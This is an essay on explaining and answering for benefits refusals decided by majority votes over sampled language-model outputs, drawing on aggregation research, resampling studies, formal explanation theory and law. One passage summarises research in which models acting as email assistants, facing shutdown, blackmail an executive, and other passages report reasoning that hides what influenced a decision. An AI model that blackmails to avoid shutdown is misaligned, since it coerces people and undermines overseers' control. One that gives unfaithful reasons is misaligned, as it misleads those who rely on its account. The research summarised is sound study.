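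In that example, eight samples gave the winning answer, but only three stated the step that separates its reasoning from the losing side's. Four stated the decisive step on the losing side. A claimant who saw only the 8 to 4 vote would not suspect that fewer samples stated the reason for the winning answer than the reason against it.

### Writing a new chain

A system can use a graph to write a new text instead of displaying the graph. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a system, called CRAFT, because samples often reach the right answer through faulty steps.

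A pilot first tested a simpler remedy, telling the model the correct answer. Four models looked for wrong steps in maths solutions, with and without the correct answer in the prompt, and 11 of the 12 comparisons showed no significant difference. When the same models wrote their own reasoning, knowing the answer slightly lowered its quality on grade-school maths for all four. It raised the scores on one reading test, but mostly because the scoring compared the text with the correct option, which the models copied. So a model that knows the answer does not reliably write better reasons for it, which is a risk for any agency that plans to have a model explain the winning answer after a vote.

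CRAFT draws five samples and deletes steps with unusual vocabulary. A model then links each remaining step to the earlier steps and facts it depends on, and gives each link a confidence score. These links form a graph. The program averages each link's score over the five samples, counting zero where a sample lacks the link, and deletes links that average below 0.3. Scores can't exceed 1, so a link that appears in only one sample averages at most 0.2 and is always deleted. A model then writes a new chain of reasoning, with one step for each point left in the graph. With GPT-5.4-nano on a set of olympiad problems, only about 28% of the original steps survived both filters.

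Ling and colleagues tested CRAFT with two inexpensive models on two logic and two maths datasets, and CRAFT was the most accurate method in seven of the eight combinations. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on OlympiadBench, it scored 73.4%, against 63.8% for a vote over ten samples. These gains are much larger than those of the consensus graph.

Agreement between samples explains only part of the gains. When Ling and colleagues ran CRAFT with one sample instead of five, leaving nothing to merge, accuracy changed by between +0.6 and −6.1 points. On OlympiadBench with Gemini, the one-sample version scored 73.8%, against 75.6% for the full system in the same comparison. Much of the benefit there seems to come from working through the problem again.

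CRAFT reads its answer from the end of the new chain, so the chain could have produced the answer, as the reasoning in a single sample could. But the chain has influences that it doesn't mention. The prompt for the final step includes the answer that most samples reached. It usually describes that answer as only a prior and instructs the model to follow its own derivation, but in some configurations the instruction is to "Generate reasoning that rigorously leads to this conclusion", which is a request for a rationalisation. Ling and colleagues report that the new chain scores higher than ordinary reasoning on "faithfulness", but their metric measures how well the steps match the problem, not whether they produced the answer.

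Later stages can change the text again. On one logic dataset, the model separately tries to prove the hypothesis. If the result contradicts the new chain, the program adds the proof attempt to the chain as numbered steps and changes the conclusion to match. With GPT-5.4-nano, the model then rewrites the whole chain with the conclusion fixed. With Gemini on maths problems, if the samples split between two answers, the model chooses between them and the program inserts its derivation as ordinary steps. A reader of the finished text can't distinguish steps based on agreement among the samples from those added by a single late intervention.

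In the benefits case, the filter would probably remove every ground. Three of the nine samples link "income too high" to No, so the link would need a weight of at least 0.9 in each of the three to reach the threshold. Weights that high are unlikely, because the weight depends partly on how many words the two steps share. The same applies to the other two patterns. The writer would have only the file, the eligibility rule and a note that most samples answered No. It could still write a fluent refusal and supply its own reason.

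*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) describes the output of aggregation as a "collective judgment reflecting the views of that group". CRAFT's output is closer to the judgment of one more group member who has read a summary of the others' views and may overrule them. The design gives up the impossibility theorem's condition of equal treatment, because this last run counts for more than the five samples. This lets it avoid contradictions between reasons and answer, as any single consistent judge can. Ling and colleagues contrast CRAFT with an earlier system that also builds a graph over several chains but returns the original chain with the best score. That system preserves the original text of a sample, but uses one sample to represent all of them.

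### Auditing the points where samples diverge

A system can also find where samples differ and have a model decide each disagreement. AgentAuditor, described by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, arranges the samples' steps in a tree. Samples share a path while their steps are equivalent and branch where they differ. At each fork, an auditing model receives the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It picks the branch with the better evidence, then the process continues along that branch.

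In one example, several agents had to work out quantities of pizza, and the correct answer had only minority support. The auditor rejected one branch that mixed up amounts for different pizza sizes and another that added a person called Kate, who was not in the problem.

Across four systems of cooperating agents, auditing was on average about 3.2 points more accurate than voting. The clearest gain came on questions where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, which voting always gets wrong. AgentAuditor chose the right answer on 65% of these in grade-school maths and 82% in a set of competition problems. Where the majority was right, it kept the right answer 97% and 92% of the time, respectively. The experiments used small, older models, and the method can't help when every sample makes the same mistake. Auditing uses only 973 tokens per question because the auditor reads just the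 parts where the samples differ.

Because of how the tree grows, every complete path through it follows the steps of at least one sample from start to finish, provided the program matched the steps correctly. The chosen path is therefore an argument that appears in at least one sample, with an answer that followed from it.

For a claimant, the record of the forks could be more informative than any count. The agency could write that the samples first disagreed about residence, where the auditor accepted the lease, and then about income, where it rejected the payslips. This would accurately describe how the system chose, and the claimant would learn which documents to contest. It would not explain why the auditor preferred one branch, because the auditor outputs only its choice. AgentAuditor can also keep several branches open. If they end in different answers, the auditor may solve the problem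 itself and pick the branch that matches its own answer, and then the earlier forks no longer explain the result.

This design gives up vote counting at each fork as well as independence between samples. The auditor is meant to follow the evidence instead, so one sample can outweigh eight, and two sets of samples with identical findings can produce different answers if their arguments differ. Majority support is used only as a fallback, when several branches stay open, they end in different answers, and the auditor does not choose between them. The order of the steps also matters, because a wrong choice at an early fork can permanently rule out the correct line of reasoning, much as the order of questions determined the ground for refusal under a sequential rule.

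Some systems overturn votes without judging each disputed step. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models debate 1,754 questions. The debates ended in a 2 to 1 split on 686 questions, and the minority was right in 25.5% of these. They then used a small classifier to determine when to choose the minority's answer, based on 22 features of the debate, such as how often the models changed their positions and how highly another model rated each side's reasoning. About four in five of the reversals that affected accuracy turned a wrong answer into a right one. But a faithful explanation of a reversal would have to cite those features, so a claimant might learn from it that the minority had held its position through every round and still not know whether to send a lease or a payslip.

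## Can the model's whole range of likely answers be explained instead?

Premise-based votes, consensus graphs and audits all work on the samples that the program drew. But in the benefits case, one model wrote all nine samples from one prompt, and another nine would have served just as well. The agency could therefore explain the model's answer distribution rather than the particular samples, by showing why this model, with this file and these settings, is more likely to answer No than Yes.

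### Draws instead of voters

Let $x$ be the prompt, including the file, and let $r$ be a reasoning text. The probability that a sample ends in answer $a$ is

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r,a\mid x)$$

The sum runs over every text the model could write before answering $a$. The vote estimates which answer has the largest total, so the explanation has to cover whatever makes that total larger or smaller. A single text contributes almost nothing to the total. If a model writes 300 tokens and gives each one a probability of 90%, the whole text's probability is about two in a hundred trillion.

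On this view, the discursive dilemma is no longer a contradiction. Suppose the three patterns in the original nine samples each have a probability of one third. The model then has a 2/3 probability each of finding the claimant resident, finding the income low enough, and answering No. These would conflict as the verdicts of one body, but they are consistent as probabilities because no sample has to accept all three. The impossibility theorems constrain rules that return one set of yes-or-no judgments, so they don't apply to a distribution. The drawback is that the claimant can't cite a two-thirds chance of being found resident as a finding of residence.

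The agency can still report what affects the refusal. Suppose the claimant proves a low income, and new samples differ from the old ones only in accepting that proof. The probability that a sample answers No falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the chance of refusal by a nine-sample vote falls from about 86% to 14%. Proof of residence has the same effect, and both proofs together reduce the chance of refusal to zero. The agency can therefore report both grounds without choosing between them, whereas an even-handed voting rule could not adopt either ground alone.

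A fact can affect the samples without affecting the voted answer. If it lowers the probability of No in each sample from 90% to 60%, a vote over 1,001 samples still returns No almost every time. An explanation should therefore state whether it measures the effect on the samples or on the voted answer.

The agency also has to establish which answer the model favours. Li and colleagues derive that, with $m$ samples, the gap between the top two vote shares should be at least $1.16/\sqrt m$. For nine samples this is 0.39, so a 6 to 3 vote, with a gap of 0.33, falls short. Their derivation treats the two shares as independent, but in a yes-or-no vote one share falls by as much as the other rises. Accounting for this raises the threshold to about 0.55, which requires at least a 7 to 2 vote.

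### Cutting a chain and running it again

A program can estimate how the likely answer changes as one text unfolds. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, cut a chain of reasoning just before a chosen sentence, had the model write the rest again many times, and compared the answers with those from runs that kept the sentence. Their measure of a sentence's importance is

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

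Here $S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_i$ is the one the model writes in its place. The condition $T_i\not\approx S_i$ keeps only the runs in which the new sentence has a sufficiently different meaning. $A_{S_i}$ stands for the answers with the original sentence in place, and $A'_{S_i}$ for the answers without it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

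$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Suppose sample 4 answers No 80% of the time when it keeps the sentence "the March payslip is over the limit", and 60% of the time when it writes something else there. The sentence's importance is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.8)+0.4\ln(0.4/0.2)\approx 0.10$.

Du and colleagues object that this number doesn't show whether the sentence made No more or less likely. If replacing the sentence had *raised* the share of Nos to about 96%, its importance would also have been about 0.10. The measure can also grow when probability moves among irrelevant answers. When the model almost always writes the same sentence at that point, few runs contain a different one, so the estimate becomes very noisy. For a yes-or-no decision, the change in the probability of No (here 20 percentage points) avoids the first two problems.

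A model may also drop an idea and bring it back three sentences later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. They applied this to a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and resampled each sentence 100 times. Sentences that look like the motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them changed the outcome by only 0.001 to 0.003 on the scale above. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues don't take this as proof that self-preservation plays no part, since their method examines only text and behaviour. Still, an agency that quotes the most reason-like sentence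 in a sample may be quoting one that had little effect on the outcome.

The same study casts doubt on tests that insert foreign text into a chain. Von Recum and colleagues ran such a test when they added errors to correct reasoning and found that models usually recovered. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail chains. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other chains had effects close to zero. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. A sentence that the model would not have written may have little effect on it, so inserting foreign text can make reasoning look less influential than it is.

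### Influences that no sentence mentions

Resampling can also trace an influence that the written reasoning doesn't mention. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice exam questions, running each one 100 times with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of the chain, then the first two, and so on, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times from each point.

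The longer the pasted portion, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for the hint's influence. Across all the chains, the word "Wait", which often comes before a model checks its work, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly changes which fact the model recalls next or whether it goes back to check.

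The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 40 chains ended in the hinted answer, and a chain that reached the same answer without a hint would probably show a rise too. Comparing whole runs with and without the hint establishes that the hint had an effect. The pasted chains show that this effect can pass through ordinary-looking sentences.

Their second study is closer to an agency's work. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. Each résumé stayed the same while the name changed, so that it suggested a Black or White woman or man. Macar and colleagues chose eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, generated 500 chains for each résumé and name, and reran each chain once from every sentence. After replacing names and pronouns with neutral words, they sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning.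 A cluster's effect is the average change in the probability of a Yes when one of its sentences appears:

$$\text{Effect}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{s_i\in C}\big[p(\text{yes}\mid s_1,\dots,s_i)-p(\text{yes}\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\big]$$

Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified pushed the decision towards No, as did sentences about skills irrelevant to the job, such as speaking Spanish. A sentence like "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a No 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Counting which sentences accompany a No would have ranked it first.

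A candidate's ethnicity or gender almost never appears among the reasons models give, but changing the name changed which other reasons appeared. Differences in how often a cluster appeared between the Black female and White male versions correlated modestly (0.25) with the cluster's effect on the decision. In a separate regression, the presence or absence of 16 kinds of sentence accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. A rejected candidate could therefore read an accurate account of which sentences counted against them without learning that those sentences would have been less common with a different name.

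Some influences leave even fewer traces in the reasoning. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 stories about personal conflicts, with and without a cue suggesting that the author was not in the wrong. At least one step lastingly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 points in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% with it. When the cue was present, the model sided with it 95% of the time. The cue had largely settled the answer before the reasoning began. Rerunning such a chain from the middle reveals little because the cue is still in the prompt, so finding its influence requires changing the prompt.

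### Changing the file

The agency can change only one thing in the file and draw new samples. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that a single run of each version is not enough, because two runs on the *same* file can differ. Their test draws many outputs from each version and measures how much the two groups differ in meaning. It then shuffles the outputs between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much. This works for memos and letters. For a yes-or-no answer, the agency can directly compare the share of No answers from each version.

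Near 50%, with $n$ runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between the shares is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

For a ten-point shift to equal two standard errors, the standard error has to be 0.05, so $n=200$ runs of each version. Testing one change therefore takes 400 runs, while the original decision took nine. A test of that size would still miss a true ten-point shift about half the time, and detecting it four times in five would take about 400 runs of each version. A three-point shift needs over 2,200 runs of each version to reach two standard errors. If a file contains 20 facts worth testing, the original and 20 altered versions take 4,200 runs at 200 each, and about one of the 20 tests would give a false alarm by chance. Resampling sentences takes even more runs. A chain of 100 sentences, with 100 reruns from each,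 takes 10,000 partial runs, which is why Macar and colleagues consider their method more suitable for later analysis than for live monitoring.

The agency needs fewer runs per file if it asks about the model's habits instead of one person's case. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model proposed attributes that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. Each version needed only one run, because the test covered between 766 and 2,500 applications per attribute. If an attribute has no influence, adding it should flip Yes to No about as often as No to Yes, so a clear imbalance is evidence of an effect. They called the influence unverbalized if the reasoning cited the attribute in at most 30% of the flipped pairs. They saved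 about a third of the runs by stopping early when the result was clear or unlikely to become clear.

Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an otherwise identical application mentioned a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. The unverbalized effects in hiring were mostly around 3 to 5 points. All the gender effects favoured women and all the ethnicity effects favoured minority groups, so an agency that tested only for the opposite bias would have missed them.

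The method can find only attributes that a person or a model has proposed. It also depends on changing one thing at a time, which is difficult in free text. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes, mostly because rewriting the applications might have changed something else as well. A benefits file would pose the same problem, since the claimant's income may appear in payslips, bank statements and a caseworker's summary. If the agency changes only the payslips, it creates a contradiction in the file, and the model may react to the contradiction rather than the income.

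### Facts that suffice and facts that would change the answer

A list of separate effects can miss facts that matter only in combination. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) therefore looks for a set of input elements that, when changed together, reduce some trait of the output, such as negative sentiment. Every element in the set must be needed for the reduction. Computer scientists have studied related explanations for simpler classifiers, where they can prove results about the explanations.

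Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, use two main definitions. A set of input features is a sufficient reason if fixing those features guarantees the output, whatever values the others take. It is a contrastive reason if changing those features alone can alter the output. The eligibility rule itself shows how the two differ:

| Claimant | Answer | Smallest sufficient reasons | Smallest contrastive reasons |
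|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, income too high | No | Income | Income |
| Not resident, income too high | No | Residence, *or* income | Residence and income together |
| Resident, income low enough | Yes | Residence and income together | Residence, *or* income |

The second row matters most to a claimant. "You are not resident" is enough to justify that refusal, but a claimant who moves back and reapplies will be refused again.

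Bassan and colleagues asked how much computation it takes to find such reasons for a group of models that decide by majority or weighted vote. A single decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions. A program can quickly check whether a set of facts is sufficient by following every branch that fits those facts and seeing whether they all end in the same answer. With several voting trees, it has to consider combinations of branches. Three trees with 100 endpoints each have up to a million combinations, and nine have up to $10^{18}$.

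They proved that no algorithm can solve these problems efficiently in every case, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are much harder to solve than to check). For a single tree or a single linear model, which adds up weighted features, checking sufficiency and finding the smallest contrastive reason both take polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. Both tasks become intractable in the worst case for both voting trees and voting linear models, even if each member is small. Fixing the number of trees makes the tasks tractable again, but with linear models they are intractable even for two members. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024) had already proved some of the results for voting trees in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*.

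For neural networks, by contrast, explaining the vote belongs to the same class of difficulty as explaining one network, because a program can quickly combine several voting networks into one larger network that computes the same result. But finding the smallest reasons for even a single network's output is intractable in the worst case.

The theorem doesn't establish that voting makes language models no harder to explain, even though they are neural networks. It concerns members that always return the same output for the same input, while sampling depends on random draws. Someone could fix the random numbers and treat the nine runs as nine fixed functions, but the resulting explanation would hold only for those numbers. The theorem also assumes a definite list of features that a program can vary freely, and a benefits file is not such a list. With random sampling, hardly any set of facts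 guarantees a No every time, so under the strict definition a sampled answer would rarely have a useful sufficient reason.

A probabilistic definition fits better. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, count a set of features $S$ as sufficient at level $\delta$ if

$$\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal D}\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\big)\ge\delta$$

The definition requires the output of the model $f$ to stay the same at least a fraction $\delta$ of the time when the features in $S$ are kept as they are in the case $x$ and the rest are drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal D$. Only the input is random, and $f$ is fixed. Applying the definition to sampled text would also mean averaging over the model's draws, which would extend their work.

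Even with a fixed model, adding a true fact to the explanation of a single case can make it worse under this definition. Suppose a claimant is resident but earns too much, and each condition holds for half of all files, independently of the other. With no facts fixed, the rule gives No 75% of the time. Fixing the fact that the claimant is resident lowers this to 50%. The averages that describe a model's overall behaviour don't have this problem. Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that, with a fixed dataset, a program can take polynomial time to find an overall explanation from which nothing can be left out, even for neural networks. The same task for a single decision is intractable in the worst case. An agency might therefore find it easier to explain how its system generally decides than to explain one refusal.

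These limits apply to exact answers in the worst case, and an agency could settle for estimates. But searching for the smallest set would still require many runs. Twenty facts form over a million possible sets, so 200 runs for each would total more than 200 million. Testing the few changes that the law makes relevant is much more realistic.

Explaining each sample separately and reporting the most common explanation would take less computation than testing changes on the whole vote, but it may miss the cause. Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2022), in *One Explanation to Rule them All*, tried something similar with 29 models that monitored pressure sensors in a simulated water network. When a sensor failed, they worked out for each model which reading would have to change to stop the alarm, then took the most common answer. That answer never identified the faulty sensor. A single explanation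 that had to work for all the models at once identified it in almost every case. Sensor readings are very different from reasoning texts, but the result is a reason to test changes on the vote as a whole.

### Why did this run refuse the claim?

A claimant might object that none of this explains their own refusal. They were refused once, in a vote over nine particular samples, and have no stake in what the model tends to do. If the model answers No 55% of the time, more than a third of nine-sample votes on the same file return Yes, and whatever makes the model favour No was equally present in those votes.

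The objection is right about small, close votes. In those, the distribution explains only the claimant's risk of a refusal, much as smoking explains a smoker's risk of lung cancer. Whether the claim is refused also depends on the random draw, which has nothing to do with the claimant's circumstances. The objection is weaker for larger votes, because a large vote almost always returns the model's most likely answer. Whatever explains why the model tends to give that answer then also explains the result of almost every run.

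Replaying the luck is another way to answer the claimant. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write each random choice of a token as a fixed calculation on random numbers. At step $i$, the program picks

$$t_i=\arg\max_t\big(\log p_i(t)+u_{i,t}\big)$$

where $p_i(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, and $u_{i,t}$ is a random number from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. The program stores the state of its random number generator at each step. Later it can change the text, reuse the same random numbers, and see what this run would have produced. The agency could then write that, with the same draws and a payslip below the limit, the vote would have been 7 to 2 for the claimant. That is an explanation of this particular run.

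Replaying a run with one detail changed has its own weaknesses. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then replayed it with the name changed to Maeve. The opening stayed the same, but Lyra ended up alone and Maeve found her lost love. Replaying a decision with a different surname might likewise turn a refusal into an approval only because a small change in the text led to different text after it. One flipped replay therefore doesn't prove bias, and here too, detecting bias takes many runs.

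The replay also depends on how the program turns random numbers into tokens, because different methods can give every token the same probability and still produce different replays. If nobody stored the random state, a program can infer possible random numbers from the finished text, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes, but more than one set will usually fit. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that this approach, at every step, raises the probability of the token the model originally chose. Replays may therefore stay closer to the original text than fresh runs would, and a claimant could hear that new evidence would have made no difference when a fresh vote would probably have gone the other way.

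## Who answers for a voted decision, and what can they show?

An agency could explain a refusal completely and still leave the claimant with nobody to complain to. To answer for a decision, someone must do more than describe how it was reached; they must defend it when the claimant objects and correct it if it was wrong. The engineer who built the voting program can explain the count but has no authority over benefits. The head of the agency has to answer for thousands of refusals without having read any.

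When one official decides a claim, the claimant knows whose decision it was, but this is harder to say when the decision comes from a vote over nine samples. Philosophers have argued about a similar problem in human groups, where a vote can produce a result that none of the voters wanted.

### A committee that grants what every member opposes

Szigeti (2014), in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, illustrates the problem using the example of a tenure committee. A candidate, Ms Borderline, deserves tenure only if her research, teaching and service are all excellent. Each of the three committee members thinks she fails a different one of these criteria. The committee votes on each criterion separately, finds by 2 to 1 that she meets each one, and grants her tenure. A rival, Ms Secondbest, objects that no member was in favour of this.

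In a 2007 article on corporate responsibility, Pettit argues that the committee itself is responsible, provided it is the kind of group that can form judgments and respond to reasons. His reasoning is roughly that if one person had wronged the rival in this way, we would hold that person responsible, but here every member has an excuse, since each opposed the result and could not have foreseen it. If only individuals can be responsible, some of the responsibility is left unassigned, which Pettit calls a "deficit in the accounting books", and people could even set up groups to do harm that is nobody's fault.

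The argument also applies to results that only a minority endorsed. If nine officials voted as the nine samples did, and the agency followed the majority on each finding, it would pay a benefit that six of the officials opposed. The three who favoured payment could accept part of the responsibility, but their votes alone could not have produced the result.

Szigeti thinks there is no gap in responsibility here. If the committee had voted only on the result, Ms Borderline could have complained that most members found her excellent on every criterion. The impossibility theorems show that no voting rule avoids such complaints in every case, and we don't usually blame people when all their options were equally open to blame. So nobody is culpable, including the people who adopted the rule. The loser may still deserve something, such as another chance a year later, because the result depended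 on something unrelated to her qualifications. Szigeti compares this to breaking a tie with a coin, which can be justified and still be unjust to the loser.

### Do samples leave the same gap?

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the debate to machines. List defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both representations. Well-organised companies and some AI systems can meet this definition. List suggests that group agents are AI systems that run on social instead of electronic hardware.

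Either kind of agent can cause harm for which no individual is fully responsible. List's example for groups is the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held adequately responsible under the law. Holding the company responsible would have closed this gap in responsibility.

List uses the example of a hurricane to point out that a responsibility gap alone doesn't make something responsible. To be responsible, an agent must be able to make moral judgments about its choices and respond to those judgments, have the information it needs, and control what it does. List thinks an AI system could meet these conditions in principle, but doesn't claim that any existing system does.

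The voting program clearly doesn't meet these conditions, since it only counts votes. The samples are less clear-cut, because a language model can discuss an objection in ordinary words. But a sample ends when it reaches its answer. If the claimant puts an objection to a tenth sample, that sample may produce a fluent apology, but it played no part in the refusal and can't pay compensation or reopen the file.

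Pettit's argument therefore doesn't carry over to samples, though this is an inference. In the tenure case, the voting rule separates the result from people who would have been responsible if they had chosen it themselves. The samples were not responsible to begin with, and would not have been even if all nine had refused the claim for the same reason. The discursive dilemma makes the refusal harder to explain, but it doesn't add to whatever responsibility gap a single run already leaves.

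For groups, the impossibility theorems help to show that a group's judgments are not simply its members' judgments, issue by issue. List concedes that no such theorem connects an AI system's judgments with those of the people around it. In a voted answer, the theorems do apply between the system and its samples, but they imply nothing about the agency's staff.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) object to the analogy between corporate and AI responsibility, partly because a corporation consists of human agents. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, raises a similar objection to his proposal for regulating autonomous AI in high-stakes settings. Under that proposal, regulators should allow such AI only if the system can bear responsibility or someone else takes over its liability. A company's directors are natural candidates to answer for the company, and have agreed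 to do so, but an AI system has no members, so a transfer of liability may fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The most plausible version of such a transfer makes a company answer for its products, which is ordinary corporate responsibility. For medical AI, the reply suggests no-fault insurance instead.

That is a fair criticism of a new legal category for AI, but it doesn't help the agency. The claimant needs ordinary institutional responsibility, which the agency already has. The claimant also doesn't have to settle whether groups have minds. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates moral agency from legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting. Companies can sign contracts and face lawsuits whatever philosophers conclude about their moral standing.

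### The people who set up the vote

Within the agency, List would look for the people who operate, authorise and design the system. In the benefits case, an official signed the letter and a manager approved the use of the model for refusals. An analyst set the number of samples at nine, chose the temperature and decided to count final answers. The agency would have paid the claimant if the analyst had chosen to count the findings in the same samples instead, so the analyst's choice settled this case, though the analyst never saw the file. The degree of responsibility calculated earlier for each No sample was 1/2, but that number measures causal influence and doesn't shift any of the analyst's blame to the samples.

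Szigeti would excuse the analyst, because every other rule has faults too. This defence seems weaker for the agency than for the committee. The committee had to grant tenure or refuse it, while the agency can count the findings, see that they conflict with the answer, and give the file to an official who reads the lease and the payslips. The claimant might still object to the official's decision, but couldn't object that a voting rule had settled it. Szigeti also accepts that individuals are to blame for bias or sloppiness in a procedure, and for deliberately arranging a paradox to escape blame. If an agency knows that close votes depend partly on luck and still refuses people on them without checking further, its conduct is closer to sloppiness than to bad luck.

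The manager must also make sure that somebody is answerable. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) makes this idea precise by counting someone as responsible for a bad outcome if they could have guaranteed that it would not happen, whatever others did afterwards. If nobody could have guaranteed this, there is a responsibility gap, and anyone who could have guaranteed that there was no gap is second-order responsible. Their example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. A reviewer who was assigned the paper is responsible, but if nobody was assigned it, the chair is responsible for the gap.

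Suppose the manager decides whether officials may overrule the vote, and an official then signs the letter. An official who may overrule the vote but signs a wrong refusal is responsible for it, because they could have prevented it by not signing. If the manager withheld that power, the official could not have prevented the wrong refusal. The manager could not have guaranteed a correct decision either, since an official with the power might not have used it. But by granting the power, the manager could have guaranteed that someone was answerable for a wrong decision, and is therefore second-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that someone is always responsible at some level when people act one after another and each acts once.

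They also report a theorem by Braham and van Hees on votes like the tenure committee's. If a procedure leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility among the voters, one voter must determine the result. Such an arrangement can be sensible among people. If one named official decides each disputed claim and uses the samples only as evidence, the claimant knows who must answer for the decision.

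### Judges who agree only on the result

An agency might reply that courts also issue binding decisions without an agreed reason. A close match is *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal courts hear certain suits involving citizens of the District of Columbia. Three justices thought Congress could pass the law even though the District is not a state. Two thought the District counted as a state for this purpose. The other four rejected both grounds.

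| | First ground | Second ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tidewater* | Congress has the power: lost 3–6 | The District counts as a state: lost 2–7 | Law upheld, 5–4 |
| Benefits case | Income too high: lost 3–6 | Not resident: lost 3–6 | Claim refused, 6–3 |

Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, complained that "conflicting minorities in combination" had produced a result that different majorities found insupportable. The judgment still bound the parties, so a decision can be valid even if its supporters disagree about the grounds. But the justices held public office, and their written opinions set out the grounds on both sides. The losing party could therefore see how the majority had divided, while a claimant who is told only that the vote was six of nine has no way to see this.

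A divided court also leaves later courts without a clear rule. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that when no rationale has a majority, the holding is the position of the justices who supported the judgment "on the narrowest grounds". The Court had to identify the holding of a 1966 decision that had protected a book from an obscenity ban. Three justices had said that a work was obscene only if, among other things, it had no redeeming social value at all. Others who agreed with the result would have protected more, and two of them thought the Constitution protected even obscene works. The Court in *Marks* treated the three justices' narrower view as the holding.

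This works when the broader grounds contain the narrower ones. A federal appeals court held in *King v. Palmer* (1991) that calling an opinion "narrowest" makes sense only when it is a logical subset of broader ones. In *Nichols v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court admitted that the test was easier to state than to apply and had baffled and divided lower courts. It agreed to hear a dispute about the test in *Hughes v. United States* (2018) but decided the case on other grounds.

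*Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972) caused similar trouble and is itself a discursive dilemma. Five justices thought that the Sixth Amendment requires unanimous juries, and eight thought that it applies to the states just as it does to the federal government. Yet five voted to uphold state convictions by non-unanimous juries. Justice Powell cast the deciding vote, for a reason the other eight rejected. When the Court required unanimity in state trials in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the justices still disagreed about whether *Apodaca* had set a precedent.

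A narrowest-grounds rule finds no narrowest ground in the six No samples. A person can be over the income limit without living abroad, or live abroad without being over the limit, so neither ground contains the other. All six samples share only the conclusion that the claimant fails at least one condition, which just restates the refusal.

The rule would help with a different split. Suppose a single month over the limit disqualifies a claimant. Three samples put the income over the limit in March, and three put it over in every month. All six include the March finding, so the agency can give it as a ground supported by six of the nine samples. A program could check for such overlaps before anyone writes the letter. The shared finding would still be a fact in one file, whereas *Marks* is about finding a legal rule for later cases.

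### What EU law requires

If the agency is in the European Union, Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A benefits agency would probably need one of the exceptions, which allows such decisions when national or EU law authorises them with suitable safeguards.

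This rule may still apply when a person signs the decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's Court of Justice read Article 22(1) broadly in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling: an automated credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, a vote that officials nearly always follow would probably count.

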